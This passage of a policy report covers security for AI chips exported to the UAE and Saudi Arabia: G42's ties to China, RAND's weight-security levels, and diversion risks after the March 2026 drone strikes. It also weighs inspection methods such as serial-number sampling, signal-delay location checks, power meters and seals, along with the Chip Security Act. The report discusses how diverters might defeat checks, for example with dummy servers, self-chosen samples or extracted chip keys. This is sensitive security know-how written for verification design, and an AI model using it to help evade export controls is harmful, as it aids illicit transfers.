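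The host state's privacy protections could also hinder American investigators. G42 executives told CSIS that a foreign government using a law such as the US CLOUD Act could obtain customers' data from the cloud platform that Core42 developed with Microsoft, but could not read it because of the platform's encryption. If a restricted customer got onto the platform under a false name, the same encryption might prevent US officials from reading the evidence.

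### What RAND's security levels would demand

RAND defines five security levels (SLs) for model weights, each according to the adversary that it should stop.

| Level | Adversary | Approximate resources | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Guarded data centers, weights kept only on servers |
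| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Tightly restricted access to weights, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on data output, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The same powers' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | An isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

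(Insiders at SL3 may have far less money than the table suggests, but they start with access.)

RAND's definitions have not changed since 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the scheme to the techniques used to build AI models and reprints the original levels and adversaries. The budgets may now overstate what an attack costs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources.

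The security levels describe how well a data center protects model weights, so they are only a partial guide to the risk of chip diversion. For example, a data center could reach SL4 and still rent 5,000 chips to a front company.

The best public description of a G42 site's security comes from CSIS researchers who toured a 21 MW data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 showed them documents listing more than 100 controls that it had voluntarily adopted from a US government catalog. The documents also listed export license requirements, including inspections, record retention and a duty to tell BIS about violations. CSIS could not fully verify the controls but found them consistent with normal commercial practice, which usually protects against privacy breaches and cybercrime but not against a full attack by a state. On RAND's scale, that probably means SL2 with parts of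 SL3, though newer buildings may be more secure.

SL4 would require much more of the operator, including confidential computing to protect the weights while chips use them. RAND also recommends vetting investors and others with influence over the company. At G42, that would include the UAE's national security adviser.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Their draft would put the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, inside sealed halls shielded against stray radio signals. Staff with the highest private clearance could enter only in pairs. Operators need years to plan such buildings. If Khazna left these features out of its first two buildings in Abu Dhabi, adding them now could require substantial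 reconstruction.

The draft is poorly suited to what the Gulf states want to build. Stargate UAE is meant to serve public bodies and businesses across the country, and a network with no outside connections can't do that. RAND concluded that a model in public use could not meet SL5 without further research.

The UAE may move to several smaller sites, which would cause another difficulty. The draft requires each group of machines with direct access to weights to stay in one facility, and large transfers between facilities to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

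They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. In Abu Dhabi, that help would have to come from the Emirati security services, which are among the possible adversaries, or from American agencies working abroad. For now, a developer that wanted SL5 protection for its best model would probably have to keep that model out of the Gulf's public-facing data centers.

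### G42 and China

G42, founded in 2018, worked with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI, owned part of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, and ran a $10 billion investment fund with an office in Shanghai, according to the Middle East Institute. In late 2023, the *New York Times* reported that US officials feared G42 could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, according to The Decoder. In December 2023, G42 said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times*, "We cannot work with both sides," according to Fortune (2023).

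G42 says it has kept that promise. One of its representatives told CSIS that the company sold its stakes in ByteDance and two Chinese hardware companies in November 2023. G42 also reported scrapping $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese equipment, though one representative conceded that much of it had already depreciated considerably. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had visited G42's sites and watched workers remove and discard Huawei machines.

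Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft president Brad Smith joined G42's board, according to Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*. Fast Company Middle East reported that both companies gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments. CSIS cites reports that the deal bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and that G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. US Defense Department contractors reportedly audit the data centers that Microsoft operates. According to The Cipher Brief, Microsoft decided in August 2024 to lease equipment instead of selling it, which gave the company more control over where it could go.

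The Biden administration publicly welcomed the result. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, called working with Microsoft rather than Huawei "generally a positive development".

Critics are less convinced by the sale of G42's Chinese stakes. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. The CSIS authors thought this looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment. They also found it odd that China had not complained publicly about the removal of its equipment, since it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps, and wondered whether the two governments had a quiet agreement. And the state telecommunications company e&, which then owned 40 percent of Khazna, was still working with Huawei. (The UAE government paid for some of the CSIS delegation's travel but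 had no say in what the authors wrote.)

The most serious allegation concerns the period before G42's promise. According to Middle East Eye, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that US intelligence had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a think tank critical of China, identifies the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. If the report is accurate, G42 was a source of militarily useful technology for China about a year before it announced the break. The report does not show that G42 has broken its promise since.

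A staff report from the Senate Banking Committee's minority cites reporting that Xiao once ran an app that American intelligence agencies had identified as an Emirati spying tool.

American opinion was still divided after the chip approvals of November 2025. One former senior official told Middle East Eye that he didn't expect the UAE to be loyal to the United States. When BIS eased the rules in July 2026, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and objected to "inaccurate" commentary (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

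The removal of Huawei equipment is the best-supported part of G42's account, although the outside witnesses work for a company that has invested $1.5 billion in G42. Much less public evidence shows how strictly G42 has checked its customers since then. One of its executives complained to CSIS that compliance costs were driving customers to less strict competitors. That gives G42 a commercial reason to relax its checks, and the July 2026 rule sets no published security standard that would prevent it from doing so.

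### The March 2026 strikes and the count of chips

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that the attack knocked two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region offline and that Iran had confirmed targeting the company. The outages disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), Amazon described structural damage, power loss and, at some sites, firefighting. It expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

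The strikes do not appear to have led to any diversion of chips, but a similar attack on a large AI cluster would make diversion much harder to detect. In an audit, the number of chips delivered should equal the total installed, in storage, under repair, lawfully transferred and destroyed, and any shortfall is counted as missing. In a normal year, few chips are destroyed, and each should have a certificate of destruction. A strike may destroy thousands, and the only evidence for some of them may be burnt metal with an unreadable label.

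According to CSIS, Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each for its Ajman site. At 2.3 kW per chip, each hall could hold about 2,200 Blackwell chips in 30 racks. If a drone wrecked one hall and salvage crews could identify 90 percent of its chips, about 220 would be unaccounted for. Those chips would be worth more than $6 million and, if they were GB300s, would be enough to exceed the November rule's limit on computing for Chinese companies.

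An evacuation sends home the people most likely to notice a theft. Firefighters and structural engineers enter without security vetting, and nobody will make them wait for an escort. If the power fails, cameras may stop recording and the chips can no longer report to the inventory system. An inspector can then only check the labels on machines without power, a check that the dummy servers in the March indictment could have passed.

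Emergency relocation creates a different gap. An operator that expects another attack may move racks to any building with enough power and cooling, and update its records later. An approved company does not have to tell BIS about a move within the UAE. A move to Bahrain would require a license, so unless Amazon already had one that covered the move, it would have to leave the chips in danger while it waited for permission.

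Working chips can also be salvaged from damaged servers. Water or smoke may ruin a server's power supply but leave some of its chips usable. Once an insurer has paid for the whole server, the owner has less reason to check which chips still work, and a salvage company may be the first to test them. With a copy of the inventory made before the attack and kept in another country, investigators would know which serial numbers to look for, but not which of the missing chips had burned.

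## Ways to check that the chips are where they should be

An inspector can visit a site, read serial numbers, time a chip's replies over a network or watch the building from outside. The smallest loss an inspector can detect ranges from a single chip to a whole data hall, depending on the method.

### End-use checks

BIS makes some end-use checks before it grants a license, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and others after delivery. For a check after delivery, an official picks a shipment, arranges a visit, compares the goods with the export papers and questions the owner. The visit shows only where the goods are that day.

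BIS's export control officer does this work in the UAE. In the early 2020s BIS had roughly ten such officers abroad and completed a little over 1,000 checks a year, some of them by agents on short trips from the United States. One officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS may have more officers now, but its checks also cover machine tools, aircraft parts and every other kind of controlled goods, so AI clusters get only a fraction of them.

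The checks are cheap. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the average cost of a BIS employee at $240,000 a year, so an officer who completes 100 checks a year costs about $2,400 per check before travel. Properly checking a hall with 35,000 chips would take far longer than checking one machine tool, and would cost more.

At an approved company's site in the UAE, the officer may have no license application or export record to compare with what is in the hall.

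Advance notice is a more general weakness. In the March 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants had time to set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. That seems right, but an American officer can't inspect a G42 building unannounced unless the company and the Emirati government have already agreed to such visits.

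### Counting and sampling

A count by serial number measures how many of the chips on a list an inspector can find. Checking all 35,000 would be slow, so the inspector can check a random sample and calculate how likely that sample is to reveal missing chips.

Suppose a share *d* of the chips is missing. A chip drawn at random is present with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* chips in a row are all present with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

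1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

With 1 percent missing and 299 inspections, that is 1 − 0.99^299, or about 95 percent.

| Chips missing | Share missing | Inspections for a 95% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 of 35,000 | 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 350 of 35,000, or 3,000 of 300,000 | 1% | 299 | 459 |
| One 72-chip rack of 35,000 | 0.21% | 1,455 | 2,237 |
| One 72-chip rack of 300,000 | 0.024% | 12,481 | 19,186 |

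(The formula allows the inspector to draw the same chip twice. An inspector who never repeats a chip needs slightly fewer, about 1,425 in the third row.)

The number of chips to sample depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. This makes sampling seem more effective than it is at a gigawatt campus, where 299 inspections could easily miss a loss of 1,000 chips.

Sampling chips is unsuitable for checking whether whole racks are missing, because an inspector can walk past and count every rack. A site with 35,000 GB300s has about 486 racks, and sampling 1,455 chips would take the inspector to about 95 percent of them anyway. Sampling is more useful for checking whether the racks contain what their labels indicate.

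The main drawback of physical inspection is the time it takes. If sliding out a tray and reading a chip's number takes five minutes, checking 299 chips takes 25 hours and checking 1,455 takes about 121. Customers also lose the use of the machines during the inspection, and interrupting a training run may idle thousands of other chips. Reading the numbers over the management network takes seconds, but it relies on records that a dishonest administrator could have edited.

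The formula works only if the inspector draws the sample. An operator who chose the 299 chips could pick only ones that are present, and the sample would show none missing no matter how many were gone. The list of chips has to come from the server maker, because the operator could leave missing chips off its own list. Drawing the sample after arriving also helps, because the operator then has no time to bring in chips from elsewhere.

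If fakes replace all the missing chips and an inspection recognizes a fake with probability *p*, the chance of finding at least one in *n* inspections is 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*, where *d* is the fraction of chips missing. When 1 percent are missing, an inspector who catches half the fakes needs 598 inspections instead of 299 for a 95 percent chance of finding one. An inspector who reads only the stickers has a *p* of zero and will find none, however large the sample. The inspector has to see the chip work, preferably by having it sign a fresh random number with a key stored in its hardware.

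If an inspector visits an operator's sites a week apart, the operator could move genuine chips between them and have the same chips counted twice. Inspecting the sites on the same day, or recording the identity of each chip inspected, would prevent this. These checks would take more work if the UAE spreads its planned campus across the country.

Some chips will also be missing from a site where none have been diverted, because they are out for repair. At the fault rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, 35,000 chips would have about 3,200 faults a year. If a quarter of those faults required sending a chip away for a month, about 67 chips would be absent at any time, nearly as many as if a rack had been stolen. A sample large enough to detect that theft would therefore usually include a chip that was only out for repair. The operator should give the inspector its repair ledger before the inspector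 draws the sample, so that the operator can't later claim a missing chip was out for repair.

### Location from signal delay

Timing a chip's reply to a server at a known location gives the maximum distance between them. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and the elapsed time.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it travels at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the sender. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would reduce the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer because part of the route could be a radio link.

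Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in China or that a network in Abu Dhabi is congested, so the server should repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply. Each extra millisecond of delay, including the time the chip takes to sign its reply, adds 150 km to the possible distance.

If a chip did not need a secret key to answer, any computer in Abu Dhabi could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. If that computer instead forwarded the request to the real chip, the round trip to China would add a delay that revealed the relay. The server that times the replies must also be trustworthy, because whoever controls it can report false times. A server housed in a G42 building and maintained by G42 staff would be a poor choice.

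The method suits some Gulf risks better than others. The western tip of China is about 2,440 km from Abu Dhabi, so even light needs about 16 milliseconds for the round trip, and a 10-millisecond reply to an Abu Dhabi server rules out all of China. It doesn't rule out Iran, which is also under a US arms embargo and whose coast is about 250 km away. Excluding Iran would require a reply in less than about 1.6 milliseconds, including the signing time. Riyadh is about 780 km from Abu Dhabi, so a 10-millisecond test can't distinguish a chip in the UAE from one in Saudi Arabia. A server in or next to the data center would help in both cases.

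The running costs are probably low because the messages are tiny and a few servers can cover a region. Nvidia's H100 and later chips already contain suitable keys, which confidential computing requires. Older chips such as the A100 would be harder to include.

A chip can't reply to a location check if it is switched off, in a crate or on a network with no outside connections. New servers may wait months for a data hall to be finished, so missing replies are common and often have an innocent explanation. A missing reply can justify a visit, but it is weak evidence of diversion. The check also fails if someone extracts a chip's key, because a computer at the declared site could then use the key to answer correctly while the chip is elsewhere.

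A location check doesn't identify who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents 300 GB300s in Abu Dhabi through a Dubai reseller, all of them will pass because they haven't moved. Only checks on cloud customers can expose that kind of diversion.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia already has a product that can partly check a chip's location. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across several data centers, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

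On November 30, 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's House interview, Nvidia made the location-tracking software compulsory for "emerging" cloud providers outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and estimates their location from server readings and communication delays. Nvidia presented the requirement as part of a wider expansion of its export compliance programs.

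Core42 and Humain rent out computing and are fairly new to the business, so the requirement probably applies to them. It probably doesn't apply to Microsoft's or Amazon's sites in the Gulf. The number of chips covered is small for a worldwide system, since the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi alone could hold up to 86,000 chips.

No outside group appears to have published a test of how well the software resists deception. The software may work well for customers who want to know where their chips are but fail against one who wants to hide them. In a useful test, independent engineers would run genuine chips in undisclosed places, tamper with the servers' software and see how many false locations Nvidia accepted. They would also count how often the system flagged a chip that hadn't moved. At a site with 35,000 chips, each checked daily, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 35 false alarms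 a day.

Nvidia also has a conflict of interest. It sells the chips, runs the test and decides what to tell BIS, and raising an alarm could lose it a customer worth billions of dollars. It stopped selling to Megaspeed, which shows that it will sometimes accept such a loss. But BIS would be in a stronger position if it received the signed replies directly.

### Power, network traffic, satellites and seals

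Other evidence can reveal missing chips without checking serial numbers. For the figures below, we assume that ordinary workload changes move a site's power use by 5 percent and that each Blackwell chip accounts for 2.3 kW.

| Evidence | What it measures | Cost | Smallest loss it could plausibly reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter for a 1 GW site | Total power | Very low, since the utility already reads it | About 22,000 chips |
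| Meter for a 5 MW hall | Power in one hall | Low | About 110 chips |
| Meter for each rack | Power in one rack | Low if the builder installed it | One rack, and perhaps a tray of four chips |
| Network traffic | Data entering and leaving | Low | A fast copy of model weights, but few missing chips |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling units and power equipment | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per image | A building, with tens of thousands of chips |
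| Tamper-evident seals | Whether someone has opened a crate or rack | A few dollars each, plus visits | One chip |

Electricity readings are most useful close to the racks, because a rack that should draw 166 kW and draws nothing needs an explanation. But a reading shows only that something is using power, which may be an older chip or a different machine. An operator who owns the meters can also change the readings, so the utility's data is better evidence, although it is less precise.

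Power readings can also reveal work that the operator didn't record. If the scheduler's log lists a hall as idle but the hall draws 4 MW all night, an administrator may be running jobs for an undeclared customer. This check could be more useful than any chip count for detecting rentals to restricted customers, but the inspector needs a meter whose readings the administrator can't alter.

Network traffic is better evidence of stolen weights than of stolen chips. The service in the earlier example, with 100,000 simultaneous users, would send out about a terabyte a day. Copying a one-terabyte model in a day would double that, and an alert operator should notice. A thief who spread the copying over 100 days would add only 1 percent to daily traffic. Encryption hides the content, so an inspector would see only the volume and destination.

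Satellite images are most useful for identifying buyers whose buildings couldn't run all the chips they ordered. The sharpest commercial images show objects about 30 centimeters across, so analysts can count cooling units and generators and estimate how many chips a building can run. If a company orders 8,000 chips for a hall with cooling for 2,000, the exporter should ask where the rest are going. But the images don't show what is under the roof, and a building with 40,000 chips could look the same as an empty one. The underground and mountain sites that Emirati officials are considering would also hide most of the equipment needed for these estimates.

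A tamper-evident seal is a tag or strip, fixed here to a server rack, that nobody should be able to remove and replace without leaving marks. The inspector records its number and fine details, then checks on the next visit that it is the same seal and still intact. Nuclear inspectors have relied on seals for decades. A broken seal doesn't show who opened the rack or why, and a good counterfeit can defeat a hurried check.

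Seals don't suit working racks, because technicians would break them constantly. With 3,200 faults a year across 486 racks, each rack has a fault about every eight weeks on average, and although a restart fixes many of these, others require opening the rack. Seals are much more useful on crates in transit, spare parts and servers waiting for a hall to open, where nobody has a routine reason to look inside. Public smuggling cases suggest that chips are also most likely to disappear there.

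### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*). The committee took up the bill a week after the Super Micro indictment, which gave it new urgency (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

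On December 8, negotiators released the text of the annual defense bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill was not yet law but that the House could vote on it that week. According to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), the bill also takes language from the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld describe measures that would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told them that the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access.

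The fullest public account of the tracking requirement is in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version that the act's sponsor submitted for the House defense bill in June. The December wording may differ. Under the June version, the Secretary of Commerce could choose among several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
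- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted server
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern

The requirements could differ by region and by company. An earlier version (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism that "permits location verification." The June text would let a company comply without any location technology if the Secretary agreed.

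The June text covers exports whether or not they need a license, so in the UAE it would fill part of the gap that the July rule left. But an American cloud company could meet the requirement with its own statement if it could verifiably certify that it continuously controls the chips, their repair and their disposal. If G42 moves its headquarters to the United States by April 2027, it might qualify to do the same. BIS could then be relying on G42's own statement about the largest stock of chips in the Gulf.

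The Secretary could also keep a record of every chip's location and current end user, and require chipmakers, sellers and operators to supply the information. No public US rule now gives an inspector in Abu Dhabi such a record. Rehman objects that the record is optional. This is probably the most important weakness in the text, because without a list of the chips that should be there, neither a sample nor a location test can show which chips are missing.

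The bill's deadlines are late for the Gulf. Rehman points out that the Secretary would have a year after enactment to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version. Stronger mechanisms might not be required for about four years. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, Humain's 27,000 new Nvidia chips and the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could be in place before the first requirement takes effect. The mechanism requirement appears to apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it might never cover those chips unless they changed hands.

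The mechanism also only has to show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning an arms-embargoed country or another that the Secretary names. A rack moved from Abu Dhabi to Bahrain without a license could therefore pass the check.

### Objections to tracking, and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's technical staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America, relaying an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Two and a half weeks after that report, Nvidia ordered some of its customers to install software that uses signal delay. That order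 makes it hard to maintain that the basic method is infeasible, but it is still unclear whether the method can withstand a determined smuggler.

The security objection is more serious. A chip that answers requests from outside has one more function that an attacker could exploit, and a flaw in that function could exist in every cluster that uses the chip. The risk depends heavily on the design. A function that can only sign a random number is much safer than one that lets an outsider change settings or shut the chip down.

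The June text partly reflects this concern. It could not be read as directing the Secretary to require a kill switch, a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area, physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. These clauses limit what the act would compel the Secretary to do, but they don't forbid the Secretary from using other powers. The text explicitly calls for a study of new vulnerabilities only in the later assessment, which is due up to two years after enactment, when the first mechanisms should already be in use.

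Foreign buyers may also dislike giving an American agency information about their data centers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says signal-delay checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is largely right about the delay test itself, which reveals a chip's identity and its location to within a circle hundreds of kilometers wide, but none of the customer's data. The proposed record of end users is much more intrusive, because it would identify who has the chips. The June text would have BIS propose flexible arrangements for countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

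Some industry groups fear that tracking would reduce American sales, but companies backing the act strongly dispute this, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 news report. The fear has some basis. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip, and Nvidia had to deny publicly that its chips contained any. A Gulf government might reasonably worry that a tracking function could later become a shutdown function.

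Supporters argue that tracking would increase sales, because BIS could approve exports that it would otherwise refuse for fear of diversion. The June text allows for this by having the Secretary recommend looser controls for chips that carry the mechanisms. That would help Humain considerably, but G42 much less, because G42 already buys without a license. Neither company could easily buy tens of thousands of comparable chips elsewhere, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia does, and the same law would cover AMD's chips.

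## What continuing security evaluation with industry would involve

The US government makes most of its decisions before a chip ships. Continuing evaluation would repeat the assessment for as long as the chips run, using evidence held mostly by private companies. Each rack count or location test gives a result for one day, and someone has to decide who runs it, how often, and who gets the data.

### Why one approval is not enough

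The rules for G42 changed twice in the year after its November 2025 approval, which covered a limited number of chips. In July 2026 BIS let the company buy unlimited chips without a license, and in November BIS limited the computing it could rent to Chinese companies. G42 may also have new majority owners by April 2027. If so, both its ownership and the rules it operates under will have changed since it was assessed for the 2025 approval.

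Customers change more often than owners. A cloud operator can sign new ones every week, and a customer that was independent in March may have a Chinese parent company by August. Technicians leave, and contractors send different crews. The chipmaker updates its firmware, the software built into a chip or server, and an update that fixes one security flaw can introduce another. Threats also change, and a security plan written in 2025 may not cover drone damage.

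*Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, makes the fullest public argument for continuous checks in the Gulf. It divides the risk into four questions: who can reach the system, where the hardware goes, what people use it for, and whether anyone independent keeps checking. A rule about hardware location, such as the Chip Security Act, mainly addresses the second. The firm discloses that it has a stake in the issue. It earns fees as the security consultant at a Saudi supercomputer, and members of its team helped design G42's compliance system while at another company.

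Companies already do some of this work. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), data centers, their customers and their suppliers must carry out risk-based due diligence to get access to controlled technology. But if each company designs its own checks, nobody is responsible for comparing the results.

### Who holds the evidence

| Party | What it knows | What it can't easily see | Why others might doubt it |
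|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Serial numbers, firmware versions, repair history | The operator's cloud customers | It profits from sales |
| Server maker | Which chips went into which server, and where it shipped them | What happened after delivery | It profits from sales |
| Operator | Installed machines, job logs, customer files, staff | Secret links between customers and foreign governments | It loses revenue if it turns customers away |
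| BIS and other US agencies | License files, export records, intelligence | Daily events at the site | They have few people abroad |
| Host state | Company registers, police records, border controls | The exporter's records | It may own the operator |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the others agree to show it | Anything outside its contract | Somebody has to pay it |

BIS would have to give operators names to look for as well as collect their reports. An operator can't learn from its job logs that a Dubai customer is a front for a Chinese company, while a US agency may know this but can't see how many chips the customer is using. Alvarez & Marsal argue that the necessary skills are closer to those of intelligence agencies than to those of regulators. If so, a program that BIS ran alone would probably miss the best-hidden customers.

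### The evaluation cycle

The cycle below combines steps from several proposals with conditions that BIS has already attached to some exports. The deadlines and pass marks are illustrative.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence handed over | Who sees it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on a baseline standard | BIS and the host state, after consulting industry | Security plan, list of owners and subcontractors | BIS, host state, auditor | A missing control or an undisclosed owner |
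| 2. Inspect before switching on | Auditor, with the server maker | Serial number list, results of chip tests | BIS, auditor, operator | A chip is absent or can't prove its identity |
| 3. Reconcile records every quarter | Operator reports, auditor compares | Inventory, repair ledger, chip-hours, power readings, owners of large customers | Auditor sees everything, BIS sees totals and mismatches | A gap that nobody explains within 10 working days |
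| 4. Test defenses every year | Authorized attackers | Full test report | Operator and auditor, with a summary for BIS | Attackers copy weights or change records unnoticed |
| 5. Report incidents | Operator, chipmaker or server maker | Notice within 72 hours, preserved logs | BIS, host state, affected customers | A late or misleading report |
| 6. Re-approve before each expansion | BIS, with other US departments | The results of steps 1–5 | BIS, reviewing departments, operator | A serious failure that the operator hasn't fixed |

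No existing standard would be enough on its own as a baseline. RAND's security levels cover only the theft of model weights, and Thiergart and colleagues' draft covers only the most sensitive systems. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for standards for high-security AI data centers and gave a role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that mostly evaluates AI models, but those standards were for military and intelligence use. A replacement for the Diffusion Rule might have filled the gap, but according to Alvarez & Marsal, the administration withdrew it from interagency review in March 2026, reportedly over unresolved disagreements.

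The firm wants a standard that specifies results and lets each operator choose its methods, since a university and a commercial cloud company work very differently. It also wants the government to publish a list of the kinds of evidence it will accept. An operator could still produce good-looking results with weak methods, so the firm accepts that evaluators would also have to inspect the methods at higher-risk sites.

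**Inspection before use.** Opening racks is least disruptive before customers start using them. The sales contract could make the inspection matter more by keeping the racks in the server maker's ownership until they pass. Zawya's *Saudi KAUST unveils Shaheen III* reports that the server maker HPE transferred ownership of a supercomputer's chips at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia in October 2025, under BIS license conditions.

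The auditor reconciles the operator's inventory with records that the operator doesn't control, such as the server maker's shipping list and the chipmaker's repair file. On the same visit, the auditor should check usage by comparing the chip-hours on customers' bills with the power readings.

In its 2024 report, RAND recommended that AI companies hire outside teams to test their security by imitating the attackers they expect to face. At a Gulf site, the test should cover diversion as well as hacking. For example, a tester could try to send working chips out with a batch of faulty ones. The host state has to authorize the test in writing, since breaking into a computer system is normally a crime.

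**Incident reports.** A reporting deadline is most urgent for incidents involving the loss of computing power or model weights, because by the time a late report arrives there is nothing left to recover. Operators may hide incidents if every report leads to a penalty, so BIS would need to treat incidents that are reported promptly more leniently than those it discovers itself. It already gives more lenient treatment to companies that voluntarily disclose export violations.

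BIS has the most influence just before a large delivery, when the operator has built a data hall and needs chips to fill it. Saudi buyers reach that point each time they need a new license. G42 reaches it in April 2027, when its approval expires, and until then it can expand without seeking re-approval.

### A year at an invented 100 MW site

This site and its events are invented for illustration. The site is in a Gulf state, draws 100 MW including cooling, and holds 420 racks of GB300s. The racks contain 30,240 chips, worth about $880 million at the price implied by the 2025 approvals.

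In January, the operator, BIS and the host state agree on the baseline. BIS notices that the cooling contractor also works for a Chinese-owned data center nearby, and the operator agrees to escort the contractor's staff. In February, the auditor counts the racks and verifies the identities of 299 randomly chosen chips. One has the wrong serial number. The server maker's records show that an assembler had swapped two trays, so the auditor corrects the list and the site opens on March 1.

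The first reconciliation takes place on June 30, after four months of operation. Chips have been failing at about the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, and the operator has sent a quarter of the faulty ones away for replacement.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Original delivery | 30,240 |
| Replacements received | 167 |
| **Total to account for** | **30,407** |
| Installed | 30,180 |
| Returned, with the chipmaker's confirmation | 167 |
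| At the repair depot or on the way there | 57 |
| Unexplained | 3 |

Two of the three turn out to be typing errors. The third is a chip that went missing from its box between the building and the depot. It is worth about $29,000 and would add almost nothing to anyone's computing power, but more chips could leave by the same route. The operator reports the loss to BIS within 72 hours and starts having two people seal each box.

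In September, authorized attackers start with one technician's password and change an entry in the inventory. The operator takes nine hours to notice and fails the test, because the baseline allows only one hour. The operator then moves the inventory to a system that server administrators can't edit, and passes a second test in November.

The September 30 reconciliation shows that a Chinese group bought a reseller's client in August. The client has been renting 288 chips since spring, which comes to 288 × 60,000 = 17,280,000 TPP, above the November rule's limit of 12,000,000. The operator has identified the client before that rule takes effect. It cuts the rental to 200 chips, exactly the limit, and applies for a license to restore the other 88. The site has no other customers from China or another arms-embargoed country. An approval in January could not have caught this, because the client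 wasn't Chinese-owned then.

In December, the operator asks to add another 100 MW. BIS approves half the chips and will approve the rest only if another quarter passes without unexplained losses.

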